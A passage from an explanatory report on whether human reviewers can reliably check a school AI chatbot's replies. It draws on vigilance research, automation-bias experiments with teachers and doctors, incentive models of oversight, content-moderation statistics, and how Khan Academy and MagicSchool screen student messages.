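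Chen and Howe had less success with planted targets. They compared double reading, which Australian breast screening uses, with single reading plus enough planted targets to raise prevalence to 44 percent. With planted targets, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with targets from those without. In one experiment, they took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 under double reading. If reviewers of chatbot replies slowed down by the same proportion, they would take about 19 seconds per reply instead of 11.3, and the class of 30 in the earlier queueing example would need at least ten reviewers instead of six.

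Planting one error for every five real replies, the ratio Becker and colleagues used, would raise the example district's staff from 105 to about 126. That seems worthwhile if it keeps reviewers alert, especially since the district would also learn how many errors they catch.

### From clocks and X-rays to text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures or simple displays, often briefly. When Mackworth's pointer skipped a step, the signal was gone a second later, whereas a chatbot's reply stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between vigilance experiments, where signals are fleeting, and medical screening, where an expert looks at an image until ready to move on. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better when they control the pace, and a study of mammogram readers whose sensitivity didn't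 decline over time. They also discuss Peter Hancock, who argues that the decline seen in vigilance experiments is largely a product of the laboratory, because experimenters make people keep watch for no good reason. Hemmerich and colleagues don't go that far, since researchers have seen similar declines in automated driving and military monitoring.

The vigilance decrement is therefore probably weaker for someone who reads yesterday's conversations at a comfortable speed. Approving replies before they are sent is closer to the laboratory experiments, because students are waiting and the reviewer has to keep up with the queue. Having to act every few seconds keeps the reviewer awake, but clicking "approve" hundreds of times an hour could easily become a habit. A tutor who watches several chats at once may not get much worse over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments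 in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout.

The prevalence effect is more likely to carry over. It appears in searches where people can look for as long as they like, and it affects specialists who know how much harm a miss could do. It may depend on feedback, though. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling drivers after each clip whether they were right, the drivers missed 26.6 percent of rare hazards and 23.6 percent of common ones, a difference that could be due to chance. School reviewers seldom learn what they missed, so they might escape the effect. But the students who missed half the blasts got no feedback during the main task either. They had, however, practiced with feedback, and the researchers told them what proportion of the cells were blasts.

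Few studies test any of this with text, and Thomson and colleagues used single words. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes content moderators reading long runs of mostly harmless posts, but there is little research on how their detection changes as the hours pass or as violations get rarer. Errors could well be harder to spot in text than in pictures. A screener can recognize a gun in an X-ray by sight, but a reviewer has to do the sum to tell whether $54 or $56 is right. Reviewers can also run their eyes down a whole paragraph without taking any of it in.

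A district could test this by asking 50 teachers to read 1,000 replies each, with ten planted errors among them. At 11.3 seconds per reply, this would take each teacher about three hours and give the group 500 chances to catch an error. Another 50 teachers could read the same ten errors among only 100 replies. If the second group caught a much larger share of the errors than the first group did in its first 100 replies, rarity would be the likely cause. If the first group caught a smaller share in the last half hour than in the first, the district would know that its reviewers needed shorter shifts.

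## Whether reviewers overrule the AI when it is wrong

An alert reviewer can read every word of a reply and still approve a mistake. One cause is automation bias, where reviewers who expect the chatbot to be right look less hard for errors. Another is anchoring, where people start from the first answer they see and often don't adjust their judgment far enough away from it.

Suppose a tutor has to approve the chatbot's solution to the jacket problem. Without a draft, she would do the sum and write $54. With the draft in front of her, she looks for anything that seems wrong. The first step is correct, $56 is a little less than $60, and the explanation reads well. To find the error, she has to do the sum herself, even though the draft seemed to save her that work. A draft also affects what a reviewer thinks about. If it offers another practice problem, she will probably think about practice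 problems and may not ask why the reply doesn't mention the car.

Wrong AI suggestions can have a very large effect on inexperienced people. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on preserving human skills as a fallback for AI, cites a 2023 experiment on reading mammograms, in which inexperienced readers' ratings were correct 79.7 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Part of that gap comes from right suggestions helping them, so it overstates the harm done by wrong ones.

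### Greek teachers and a wrong grade

The most direct evidence about teachers comes from an experiment with 1,339 of them in Greece. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed each teacher one student's exercise with an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10 already on it. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, so the teacher could easily work out the fair grade. Some exercises had four correct parts and deserved an 8, and others had one correct part and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly chose whether to tell teachers that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system.

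Each teacher then gave a grade. The researchers measured how far it was from the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22 percent larger, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by about 14 percent. When the grade was too lenient, the label had no statistically significant effect. But the uncertainty ranges from a gap 0.63 points smaller to one 0.41 points larger, so the label could still matter about as much as it did for harsh grades.

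The wrong grade seems to have influenced the teachers more than the label did. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, so on average the teachers removed only between a third and a little over half of the error, even with the answers marked for them. Anchoring probably explains some of the remaining error. We can't tell how much, because no group graded the work without seeing a suggested grade, and some teachers may dislike giving anyone a 2.

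The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues think teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the AI as competent. There is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the main result, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and teachers rated the AI's ability below a human colleague's in both scenarios.

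Telling a student that a correct answer is wrong, as the AI feedback on statistics exams did, is a chatbot's equivalent of a harsh error. The Greek results suggest that reviewers may be too willing to let such replies through. But we can't convert the 22 percent into a number of missed replies, because it compares two labels, whereas a chatbot's reviewers know that every draft comes from an AI. A partial correction can also bring a grade closer to the right one, but a chatbot's wrong answer is still wrong after a tutor changes it from $56 to $55.

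The task was easier than real reviewing in some ways, because teachers had the answers and judged only one exercise. But no real student's grade was at stake, and the typical teacher finished the whole survey in about seven minutes. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on AI or think more independently.

The team is now developing training for teachers. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. This fits with the finding that simple warnings did not reduce the prevalence effect.

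### Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients

Medicine has a closer parallel to reviewers approving a chatbot's messages before students see them. Patients at many US health systems can write to their doctors through an online portal, and some systems now use AI to draft the replies. A doctor or nurse can send the draft, edit it or write a new one.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and planted errors in four of the drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each one got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

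The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Since they missed about 67 percent of the errors, they must have edited roughly another 22 to 32 percent of the drafts without correcting the error. Editing is therefore poor evidence that somebody has checked the facts. The same doubt applies to the tutors' edits in the LearnLM trial, which were mostly for pace, clarity and tone.

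This was a small simulation in one hospital system, and a medical error may be harder to spot than a wrong sum. But 22 percent of the drafts were faulty, a far higher share than a chatbot's reviewers would normally see. The prevalence effect suggests that the doctors would have done worse if errors had been rarer. If the example district's reviewers missed two-thirds of bad replies, about 6,700 a week would reach students.

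The doctors did have one advantage over software. As Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Fox and colleagues had AI models score clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations, then compared each complete note's score with that of a copy missing a fact. The incomplete copy scored lower only 50 to 63 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The problem with the chatbot's reply about the car is mainly an omission, so a person may be more likely to notice it than a model asked whether the reply looks all right.

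Outside simulations, doctors and nurses mostly ignore the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in working health record systems. Average use in the pilots was no higher than 20 percent. In one pilot, staff used only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. The review found no clear evidence that drafts save time, and in one study doctors spent longer reading. Across the 35 studies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adoption was also low, staff nearly always had to edit, and time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work.

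Staff also spend time on drafts they don't use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York who used 19.4 percent of their drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that got no reply, which gave staff more to read. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found the drafts saved about 20 seconds per response, though reviewing and editing them might cancel that out.

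Doctors reject most drafts in practice but approved many bad ones in the simulation. These findings are compatible because a doctor can discard a draft for being long-winded or irrelevant without checking its facts. The dangerous drafts are the ones that seem good enough to use. A tutor with 11 seconds and a student waiting also has a much stronger reason to use the draft than a doctor answering messages in the evening.

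All seven studies in working record systems used GPT-4, which is far behind today's models. Newer models would presumably write drafts that get more use and contain fewer errors, but reviewers would then have less reason to look for errors.

### Why better AI makes careful checking expensive

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI errors become rarer, an organization has to pay more to keep people checking carefully. Reviewers put in the same effort on every output, but that effort makes a difference less often.

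Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work through the mathematics. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes an effort *e* catches a share *q*(*e*) of the errors. The final output is then correct with probability:

$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

If 1 percent of the AI's replies are wrong (*p* = 1 percent) and reviewers get a bonus for each correct reply, a perfect reviewer earns only about 1 percent more in bonuses than one who approves everything unread.

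In a simple case, the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches that share of the AI's errors, and the effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and the reviewer gets a bonus of *R* for each correct reply, the reviewer does best by choosing *e* = *Rp*. To get the reviewer to catch 80 percent of errors, the employer has to set *R* at 0.8/*p*. That is 8 when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, 80 at 1 percent and 800 at 0.1 percent.

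Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme based only on whether the outputs are correct, the cost of motivating reviewers grows without limit as errors disappear. More complicated bonuses may slow the rise but can't stop it. Random spot checks don't help either, because they will nearly always find a correct reply even when the reviewer is lazy.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. In the simple case, if a share *ρ* of the replies contain planted errors and each catch earns a bonus *b*, the reviewer chooses *e* = *ρb*, however good the AI is. Planting errors in a tenth of the replies and paying 8 for each catch gets the reviewer to catch 80 percent of errors. Planted errors can therefore give reviewers a reason to check as well as keep them alert. The method works only if reviewers can't recognize a planted error without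 checking, so the researchers suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI made in the past.

The theory assumes that reviewers care only about their pay and effort and that nobody can see how hard they work. A teacher has other reasons to be careful with a student they know. But the Wharton article warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. There is some evidence that people do ease off. In the experiments in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people put in less effort when the AI was confident. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. By that account, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

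According to the Wharton article, some organizations might rationally prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. This would be a poor choice for a school, since reviewers would miss some of the extra errors and students would receive them. Planted errors can also keep reviewers engaged, without that risk, provided the software reliably stops them from reaching students.

Reviewers may also get worse at the job itself. In a model in *The Institutional Window*, people keep their skill by working on the cases where the AI fails, and lose it when the AI does the work. The share of cases they must handle themselves to stay equally skilled is:

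$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how fast people learn from failures and *γ* is how fast skill fades. If skill fades a twentieth as fast as failures build it, people must handle a third of cases when the AI fails 10 percent of the time and 83 percent of cases when it fails 1 percent of the time. The problem is probably smaller than the model predicts for teachers, who do plenty of math without a chatbot. It is more worrying for someone whose whole job is approving drafts.

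### When a check is worth its cost

Even a well-motivated reviewer shouldn't check everything at any price. Checking pays when the error rate is higher than the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error that gets through. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of the errors, the rule becomes:

$$\text{error rate} > \frac{\text{cost of a check}}{d \times \text{cost of an escaped error}}$$

At a tutor's median pay, the example district's 105 reviewers would cost $4.2 million a year to check 52 million replies, or about 8 cents per reply. Suppose the district decides that a wrong math fact does $5 of harm, counting the student's wasted practice and the teacher's time to correct it. With perfect reviewers, checking pays if more than 1.6 percent of replies contain such an error. If reviewers catch only a third of the errors, as the doctors did, the threshold rises to 4.8 percent. Bad replies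 make up 1 percent of the district's total, so checking every reply wouldn't pay even if all the bad ones were wrong math facts. At the LearnLM trial's known error rate of 0.14 percent, a wrong fact would have to do almost $60 of harm to justify even a perfect check.

The sums are very different for disclosures. Suppose the chatbot mishandles 10 disclosures a week, or one in 100,000 replies, and the district puts the harm from each at $100,000. If reviewers catch a third of them, each check prevents an average of 33 cents of harm and costs 8 cents. If they catch one in 20, each check prevents only 5 cents of harm. These amounts are invented, and many people would object to putting a price on a child's safety. Even so, the case for approving every reply may depend less on how often the chatbot gets math wrong than on whether a hurried reviewer notices a disclosure.

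The rule also applies to each reply separately. "What's 2x – 10x?" is much less likely to contain a serious problem than an answer to a message about home, so checking can be worthwhile for the second but not the first. The calculation leaves out the downside of making students wait, and it compares checking only with doing nothing.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long people should spend checking longer documents that AI drafts. In one example, a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error that is there and 10 minutes to fix it, while an error that gets through wastes 600 minutes. Checking then saves time if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85 percent, of drafts are wrong. The best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft at a 10 percent error rate and less than a minute at 1 percent. In both cases, errors remain in 0.85 percent of the finished documents. In this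 model, better AI makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until it is good enough for people to stop checking.

In the model, if drafts are wrong often enough, a reviewer who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once others have dealt with the extra errors. Underestimating the AI's reliability by the same factor wastes only 7 minutes. A district that judges reviewers by how many replies they clear in an hour would therefore favor reviewers who trust the AI too much. Lijo tested the model's prediction only on AI reviewers. One that was told the error rate was a tenth of the true figure checked far less and let a wrong number through in 22.5 percent of documents, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

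### Whether reviewers know something the AI doesn't

Defenders of human review can reply that the reviewers in these experiments lacked the personal knowledge that makes people useful. The Greek teachers knew only what was on the screen, and several objected, writing that a fair grade might depend on an illness, a learning difficulty or trouble at home. The doctors in the simulation were not answering their own patients. A teacher who reads a real conversation may know things about the student that the chatbot has no access to.

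In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information that the AI didn't have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions didn't, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias. People also underused AI predictions in the study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, so it is hard to claim that people always defer to machines. However, a prediction is easier to disregard than a finished reply, because a radiologist still has to reach a conclusion, while a tutor can just click "approve".

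Evidence from AI drafts in medicine also fits the argument. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that drafts often missed clinical context in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations. Doctors who know their patients can supply that context, which may be one reason they rewrite so much. In some of the studies Hu and colleagues reviewed, drafts became more useful when the AI received the doctor's latest assessment and plan. The reviewer's advantage shrinks as AI gets more of this information.

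People don't always use relevant information when they have it. Digital Health Insights reports that, in experiments, doctors kept relying on an AI's wrong classification of patients even when they saw evidence against it. They were apparently no better at spotting the mistakes than people without medical training.

Reviewers also differ in what they know. A contractor who sees only the current conversation could know less about the girl than a chatbot with access to her earlier chats. Knowing the girl doesn't help a reviewer check the $56, because the reviewer and the chatbot have the same problem in front of them. The reviewer's best protection against a wrong answer there is probably to do the sum before reading the draft. Review software could require this by hiding the draft until the reviewer had typed an answer, though reviewing would then take much longer than 11 seconds.

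## What content moderators' work shows about reviewing all day

The experiments on rare errors and automation bias mostly lasted minutes or hours. Content moderators at social media companies do similar work full time for months or years. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands of moderators worldwide.

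### A moderator's day

Revealing Reality's *Cleaning Up in the Attention Economy* draws on interviews in 2022 with five current or former moderators at an unnamed video platform. They reviewed videos that software and a first round of moderators had already filtered. They still had to review 1,300 to 1,700 videos in an eight-hour shift, and several remembered a target closer to 1,000 when they started. Depending on how the company counted their lunch hour, they had 14 to 21 seconds per video to decide whether it broke the rules, which kept changing, and to choose from several hundred tags. A separate team rechecked about 10 percent of their decisions, and too many mistakes could cut their bonus. Starting pay was about £24,000 to £25,000 a year, and one of the five got the job with no experience in moderation.

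Other accounts of the work give similar figures. Moderators usually spend 10 to 30 seconds on each decision, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 700 to 2,000 items a day.

At about 1,900 replies a day, each reviewer in the example district would be near the top of the range for content moderators and above a target that the five moderators in Revealing Reality's research called unmanageable. At that target pace, the district would need 118 to 154 reviewers instead of 105. At the older pace of 1,000 items a day, it would need 200. Reading a one-line reply takes less time than watching a video, but reviewers would also have to check math, which the moderators didn't have to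 do.

The moderators met their targets by watching less carefully. One watched up to four videos at once at four times the normal speed. Another sped up cooking videos, which was a sensible way to save time because people rarely swear in them. A third approved a video with Russian captions after playing it at high speed, and his manager told him to watch it again more slowly. A reviewer of homework chats would probably skim the ones about fractions to save time, but a child may well mention trouble at home in one of them.

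Review software can also encourage shortcuts. The Conversation (2025) describes a moderator who needed two steps to remove a post but four to make it less visible. To save time, she skipped posts that needed four steps, and they often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. A tutor who can approve a draft with one click but needs a minute to rewrite it has a similar incentive to take the quicker option, especially if the district counts how many replies each tutor clears. An "unsure" button would help here too, because using it takes no longer than approving.

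### How few moderators there are

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish figures on their moderation twice a year. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's August 2026 report lists 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and 189 million monthly users. That is one moderator for about every 50,600 users. At that ratio, the example district of 50,000 students would have one reviewer.

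*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Snapchat had the most Danish-speaking moderators per user, with 21 for every million users in Denmark. At that ratio, the example district would also have one reviewer.

Platforms manage with so few people because software makes most of the decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. The remaining 6.1 million removals come to about 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators look at many more items, since they also check posts they leave up. But most platforms moderate posts only after publishing them, as Revealing Reality notes, so there is little precedent in the industry for approving every message before it is shown.

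Review after publication can be slow, even when a user has reported the problem. When people in the EU reported illegal content, the median time to act was 3 hours at X, 15 at Facebook, 48 at Instagram and 63 at Snapchat. Software handled almost none of these reports. LinkedIn's median was 416 hours, more than 17 days. A school that took as long as Instagram would reach the girl in the invented conversation two days after she wrote about the car.

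Staff numbers can make a platform's capacity look larger than it is. According to the Danish study, few platforms report whether their moderators work full time, and some count a person who speaks three languages three times. Capacity also varies by language. Facebook and Instagram together list 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish but only one who speaks Maltese. A district would have a similar problem, because a chatbot can answer a student in Vietnamese or Haitian Creole even if no reviewer can read the answer.

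### How often moderators agree

Published figures on how often trained moderators agree with one another are hard to find. The closest substitute comes from psychologists who gave members of the public a version of Facebook's rules and asked whether various images broke them. In *No Evidence of Protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) report that in earlier studies, at least 95 percent of people said the clearest violations, such as a dead body, broke the rules. For more subjective images, such as a person held at gunpoint, 38 to 90 percent said so.

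If a share *p* of people say that an image breaks the rules, the chance that two people chosen at random agree is:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If each person is right 95 percent of the time, two people agree about 90 percent of the time. For the subjective images, they agree between 50 and 82 percent of the time, and two people tossing coins would agree 50 percent of the time. Trained moderators presumably do better, but many judgments about tutoring are subjective too, and two good teachers could easily disagree about whether a hint gives away too much.

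Rechecking a tenth of all replies would raise the example district's staff from 105 to about 116, and the results would be harder to interpret when reviewers disagreed. Revealing Reality's moderators had to justify decisions that differed from a co-worker's, even though the co-worker could have been wrong. A second reader can settle who was right about arithmetic, but rechecking hints may mostly reward reviewers who think alike.

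### Why appeals don't measure accuracy

Users in the EU can complain when a platform removes a post or suspends an account, and platforms often give way. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. The Danish study gives these figures for the second half of 2025:

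| Platform | Complaints per month | Median time to handle one | Share reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 7 hours | 69% |
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 1.9 hours | 46% |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 0.2 hours | 40% |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 1.1 hours | 30% |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 7.3 hours | 28% |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 4 hours | 27% |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 11 hours | 12% |
| X | 105,156 | 104 hours | 6% |

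The 46 percent covers only decisions that people complained about, so it isn't TikTok's overall error rate. According to Global Dating Insights, later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of TikTok's automated decisions. Both numbers could be right, because people are more likely to complain about a decision that was wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, and 24 of the removals are mistakes. If 12 of the 24 people affected complain, along with 14 of the other 976, the platform gets 26 complaints and should reverse 12 of them, or 46 percent.

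A low reversal rate can be just as misleading. X reversed only 6 percent of complaints, but three out of four never got a decision. Of those that did, X reversed roughly a quarter. The rate also depends on what counts as a complaint. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard puts YouTube's reversal rate for the same six months at 9.6 percent, compared with 27 percent in the Danish study.

The rates also don't measure how well people review, because software made many of the original decisions and the platforms' reports don't show whether people or software handled the complaints. Software seems likely to have handled a good share of them, given Instagram's median of 12 minutes.

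Complaints also mostly reveal false alarms, because people whose posts are removed have a reason to object. Complaints are less likely to reveal misses, which are the main worry with a chatbot. A student who believes the jacket costs $56 sees no reason to complain, and the girl who got tips for not noticing her hunger may have been grateful for them. So a district that receives few complaints can't conclude that its reviewers are catching the errors.

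### Distress and turnover

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. The survey included the CORE-10, a questionnaire that scores psychological distress over the past week from 0 to 40. About 24 percent had moderate to severe distress, and about 34 percent scored at least 13, a level associated with clinical depression. In an earlier anonymous online survey, the figures were about 35 and 48 percent. That survey may have attracted moderators who were already struggling, which is less of a concern with the company survey because most of the moderators responded.

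Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it even less often scored about the same as the weekly or monthly group. This suggests that frequent exposure does harm, though the survey can't prove it. But half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

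A survey of current staff also leaves out anyone who has already quit, so it may understate the harm. These moderators had been in the job for an average of 21 months. Three of Revealing Reality's five had left within two years, and a fourth had taken five months of sick leave. If the example district's reviewers stayed for an average of two years, the district would have to hire and train about one new person a week to keep a staff of 105.

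Attempts to protect moderators have had disappointing results. Facebook lets its moderators blur images or view them in grayscale. To test these options, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original, blurred or grayscale form. Neither blurring nor grayscale significantly affected people's mood, their anxiety or how often the images came back to mind soon afterward. In a second study, 365 people chose their own format, and those who chose blur or grayscale did no better.

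Few of these participants were moderators, and a session lasted about half an hour, so the measures could still help moderators over months of work. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which working moderators used either grayscale or blur for two weeks. Their positive feelings increased with grayscale and decreased with blur, which they found frustrating. Neither format affected their negative feelings.

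Journalists are advised to imagine a pane of bulletproof glass in front of the screen when they view graphic images. McDonough and colleagues tested this advice with 202 people and found that it made no detectable difference. They also describe a study in which experienced moderators looked at pictures such as baby animals during their breaks and ended up more stressed.

Counseling may help somewhat. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but not significantly less distress overall. Those who worried about the services' confidentiality were more distressed, so a school that offers its reviewers counseling should probably use an outside counselor.

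### Coming to believe false claims

Moderators may also start to believe what they read. People tend to find a claim more credible when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with 199 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After some unrelated questions, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones.

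The moderators rated 48.5 percent of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3 percent of the new ones. The increase was similar for true and false headlines. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, the researchers asked some of them to judge the headlines' accuracy the first time they saw them. For those moderators, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable.

The wording of the question probably matters, because warning people doesn't seem to work. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* pooled studies and found that telling people some statements might be false made no significant difference. A reviewer who checks only whether replies are suitable for children may be much like the moderators who rated headlines for interest. If a chatbot keeps repeating a wrong fact about photosynthesis, the reviewer could gradually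 come to accept it. Review software could instead ask whether each factual reply is correct. This question is easy to add, but answering it could become as habitual as clicking "approve".

### How reviewing a school chatbot would differ

The two jobs differ in ways that make some of these problems smaller in schools and others larger.

| | Social media moderator | Reviewer of a school chatbot |
|---|---|---|
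| Material | Posts and videos, some showing violence or abuse | Mostly schoolwork, with an occasional disclosure |
| Knowledge needed | The platform's rules, the language and the culture | The school subject, how children learn and how they talk about trouble |
| Privacy | Mostly content that people chose to share | Private messages from a child the reviewer may know |
| Possible actions | Remove, restrict, label or leave up | Approve, rewrite or get help for the student |

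Real problems are also much rarer in the example district's replies than in a moderator's queue of user reports. Facebook acted on about 9 of every 100 items that users reported as illegal, and X acted on 64. Only 1 in 100 of the district's replies is bad, so the prevalence effect should be a bigger problem for its reviewers than for moderators reviewing user reports.

Schools would also find it harder to recruit reviewers. Revealing Reality's platform could hire people from hotels and travel agencies and teach them its rules. A district needs people who can tell whether a chemistry explanation is right and whether a 13-year-old is joking, and many who can do both already work as teachers. High turnover would also do more damage, because schools would lose what each departing reviewer had learned about the students.

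Reviewing students' chats should be much less distressing than content moderation, since a reviewer may go for days without reading anything worse than a rude remark. But a child's disclosure could be harder to put aside than a stranger's video, especially if the reviewer teaches the child or never learns what happened afterward. Reviewers also couldn't rely on blurring, even if it works for moderators, because they have to read the words.

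How a district divides the work could matter a great deal. Suppose 200 student conversations a week contain something upsetting. If 105 people approve every reply and each conversation stays with one reviewer, each reviewer sees about two upsetting conversations a week. If software picks out the upsetting conversations and five people review them, each person reads eight a day. Contractors who review school alerts already work somewhat like this. The district would save 100 salaries, but the five reviewers would have the daily exposure that Spence and DeMarco found among the most distressed moderators.

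## Automatic screening with people reviewing the flags

Khanmigo handles hundreds of thousands of interactions a day, and "a human just can't monitor those", says Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer. So Khan Academy, like MagicSchool, has software check every message and alert an adult to the few that look worrying. DiCerbo was speaking in AI for Education's webinar *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, held before the release of GPT-5.

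### From a student's message to a teacher's inbox

Suppose the girl in the invented conversation uses Khanmigo through her school district. When she writes that she is skipping meals, the software scores her message for several kinds of content. DiCerbo lists hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. If a score passes Khan Academy's threshold, the software flags the conversation. Setting the thresholds takes judgment, because the software should flag talk of guns but not an essay about World War II weapons.

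Khan Academy then automatically sends an email and a notification. If the girl is working on a Khanmigo assignment, they go to the teacher who set it. Otherwise, they go to the primary teacher of each of her classes that the district has synced. A student with six teachers could set off six identical emails, and each teacher might assume another is dealing with it. Administrators hear only about flags above a certain severity, and only if the district has asked for this. The emails to teachers have the same format whether the student swore or mentioned self-harm. A parent linked to a district account gets no alert but can read the flagged messages in the chat history, which is a risk for the girl if her mom's boyfriend can open that history.

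The alerts go out before anyone at Khan Academy has read the conversation. When DiCerbo described the system, a support team reviewed all the flags every morning, along with a random sample of unflagged conversations. If the girl wrote at 9:30 p.m., the first adult to see her message that night would have to be a teacher checking email at home.

MagicSchool screens every message that students send. The district chooses whether to flag or block messages in each category of problem. When a message is blocked, the student sees a notice that the district wrote and can continue the conversation. The software takes the assignment and earlier messages into account, so it should ignore "this homework is killing me" and an essay about self-harm in a novel. MagicSchool's urgent categories cover self-harm, violent threats, violent anger and signs of distress such as hopelessness. None of them clearly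 covers an adult mistreating a student. The girl's message about the car contains no threat or hopelessness, so it might not raise an alert.

In Anthropic's customer interview *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, MagicSchool's staff say they screen 8 to 10 million student messages a month. They use Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to look for self-harm and distress. The app alerts the teacher immediately, and administrators decide who also gets an email. Some districts pay another company for human review of flags after hours, but the staff don't mention any reviewers of their own. So with both products, the first person to review a flag is usually a teacher who also has a class to teach.

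### How educators labeled Khan Academy's messages

Khan Academy used to rely on a commercial moderation service and wanted software that better reflected what is appropriate in a school. It hired HumanSignal, a data-labeling company, to build a set of messages with reliable labels. The labelers were K–12 educators and childcare professionals with degrees in child psychology or human development. They first decided whether each message was appropriate for a school, then picked out credible risks to somebody's safety.

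Three people labeled every message. All three agreed at least 90 percent of the time, and the majority decided most of the other cases. About 5 percent of the labels needed further review, and 2 percent changed as a result. A single reviewer with 11 seconds per reply can't be nearly as careful.

However, the high agreement may partly reflect how easy most messages are to judge. Suppose 95 of every 100 messages are plainly harmless and all three people say so. They could disagree on all of the other five and still agree 95 percent of the time. HumanSignal gives no separate agreement figure for the risky messages, which matter most.

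The educators' judgments set the standard that the software applies to millions of messages, but they don't protect any particular student. If the educators labeled few messages like the one about the car, the software would have little to learn from.

### Why nearly all flags are false alarms

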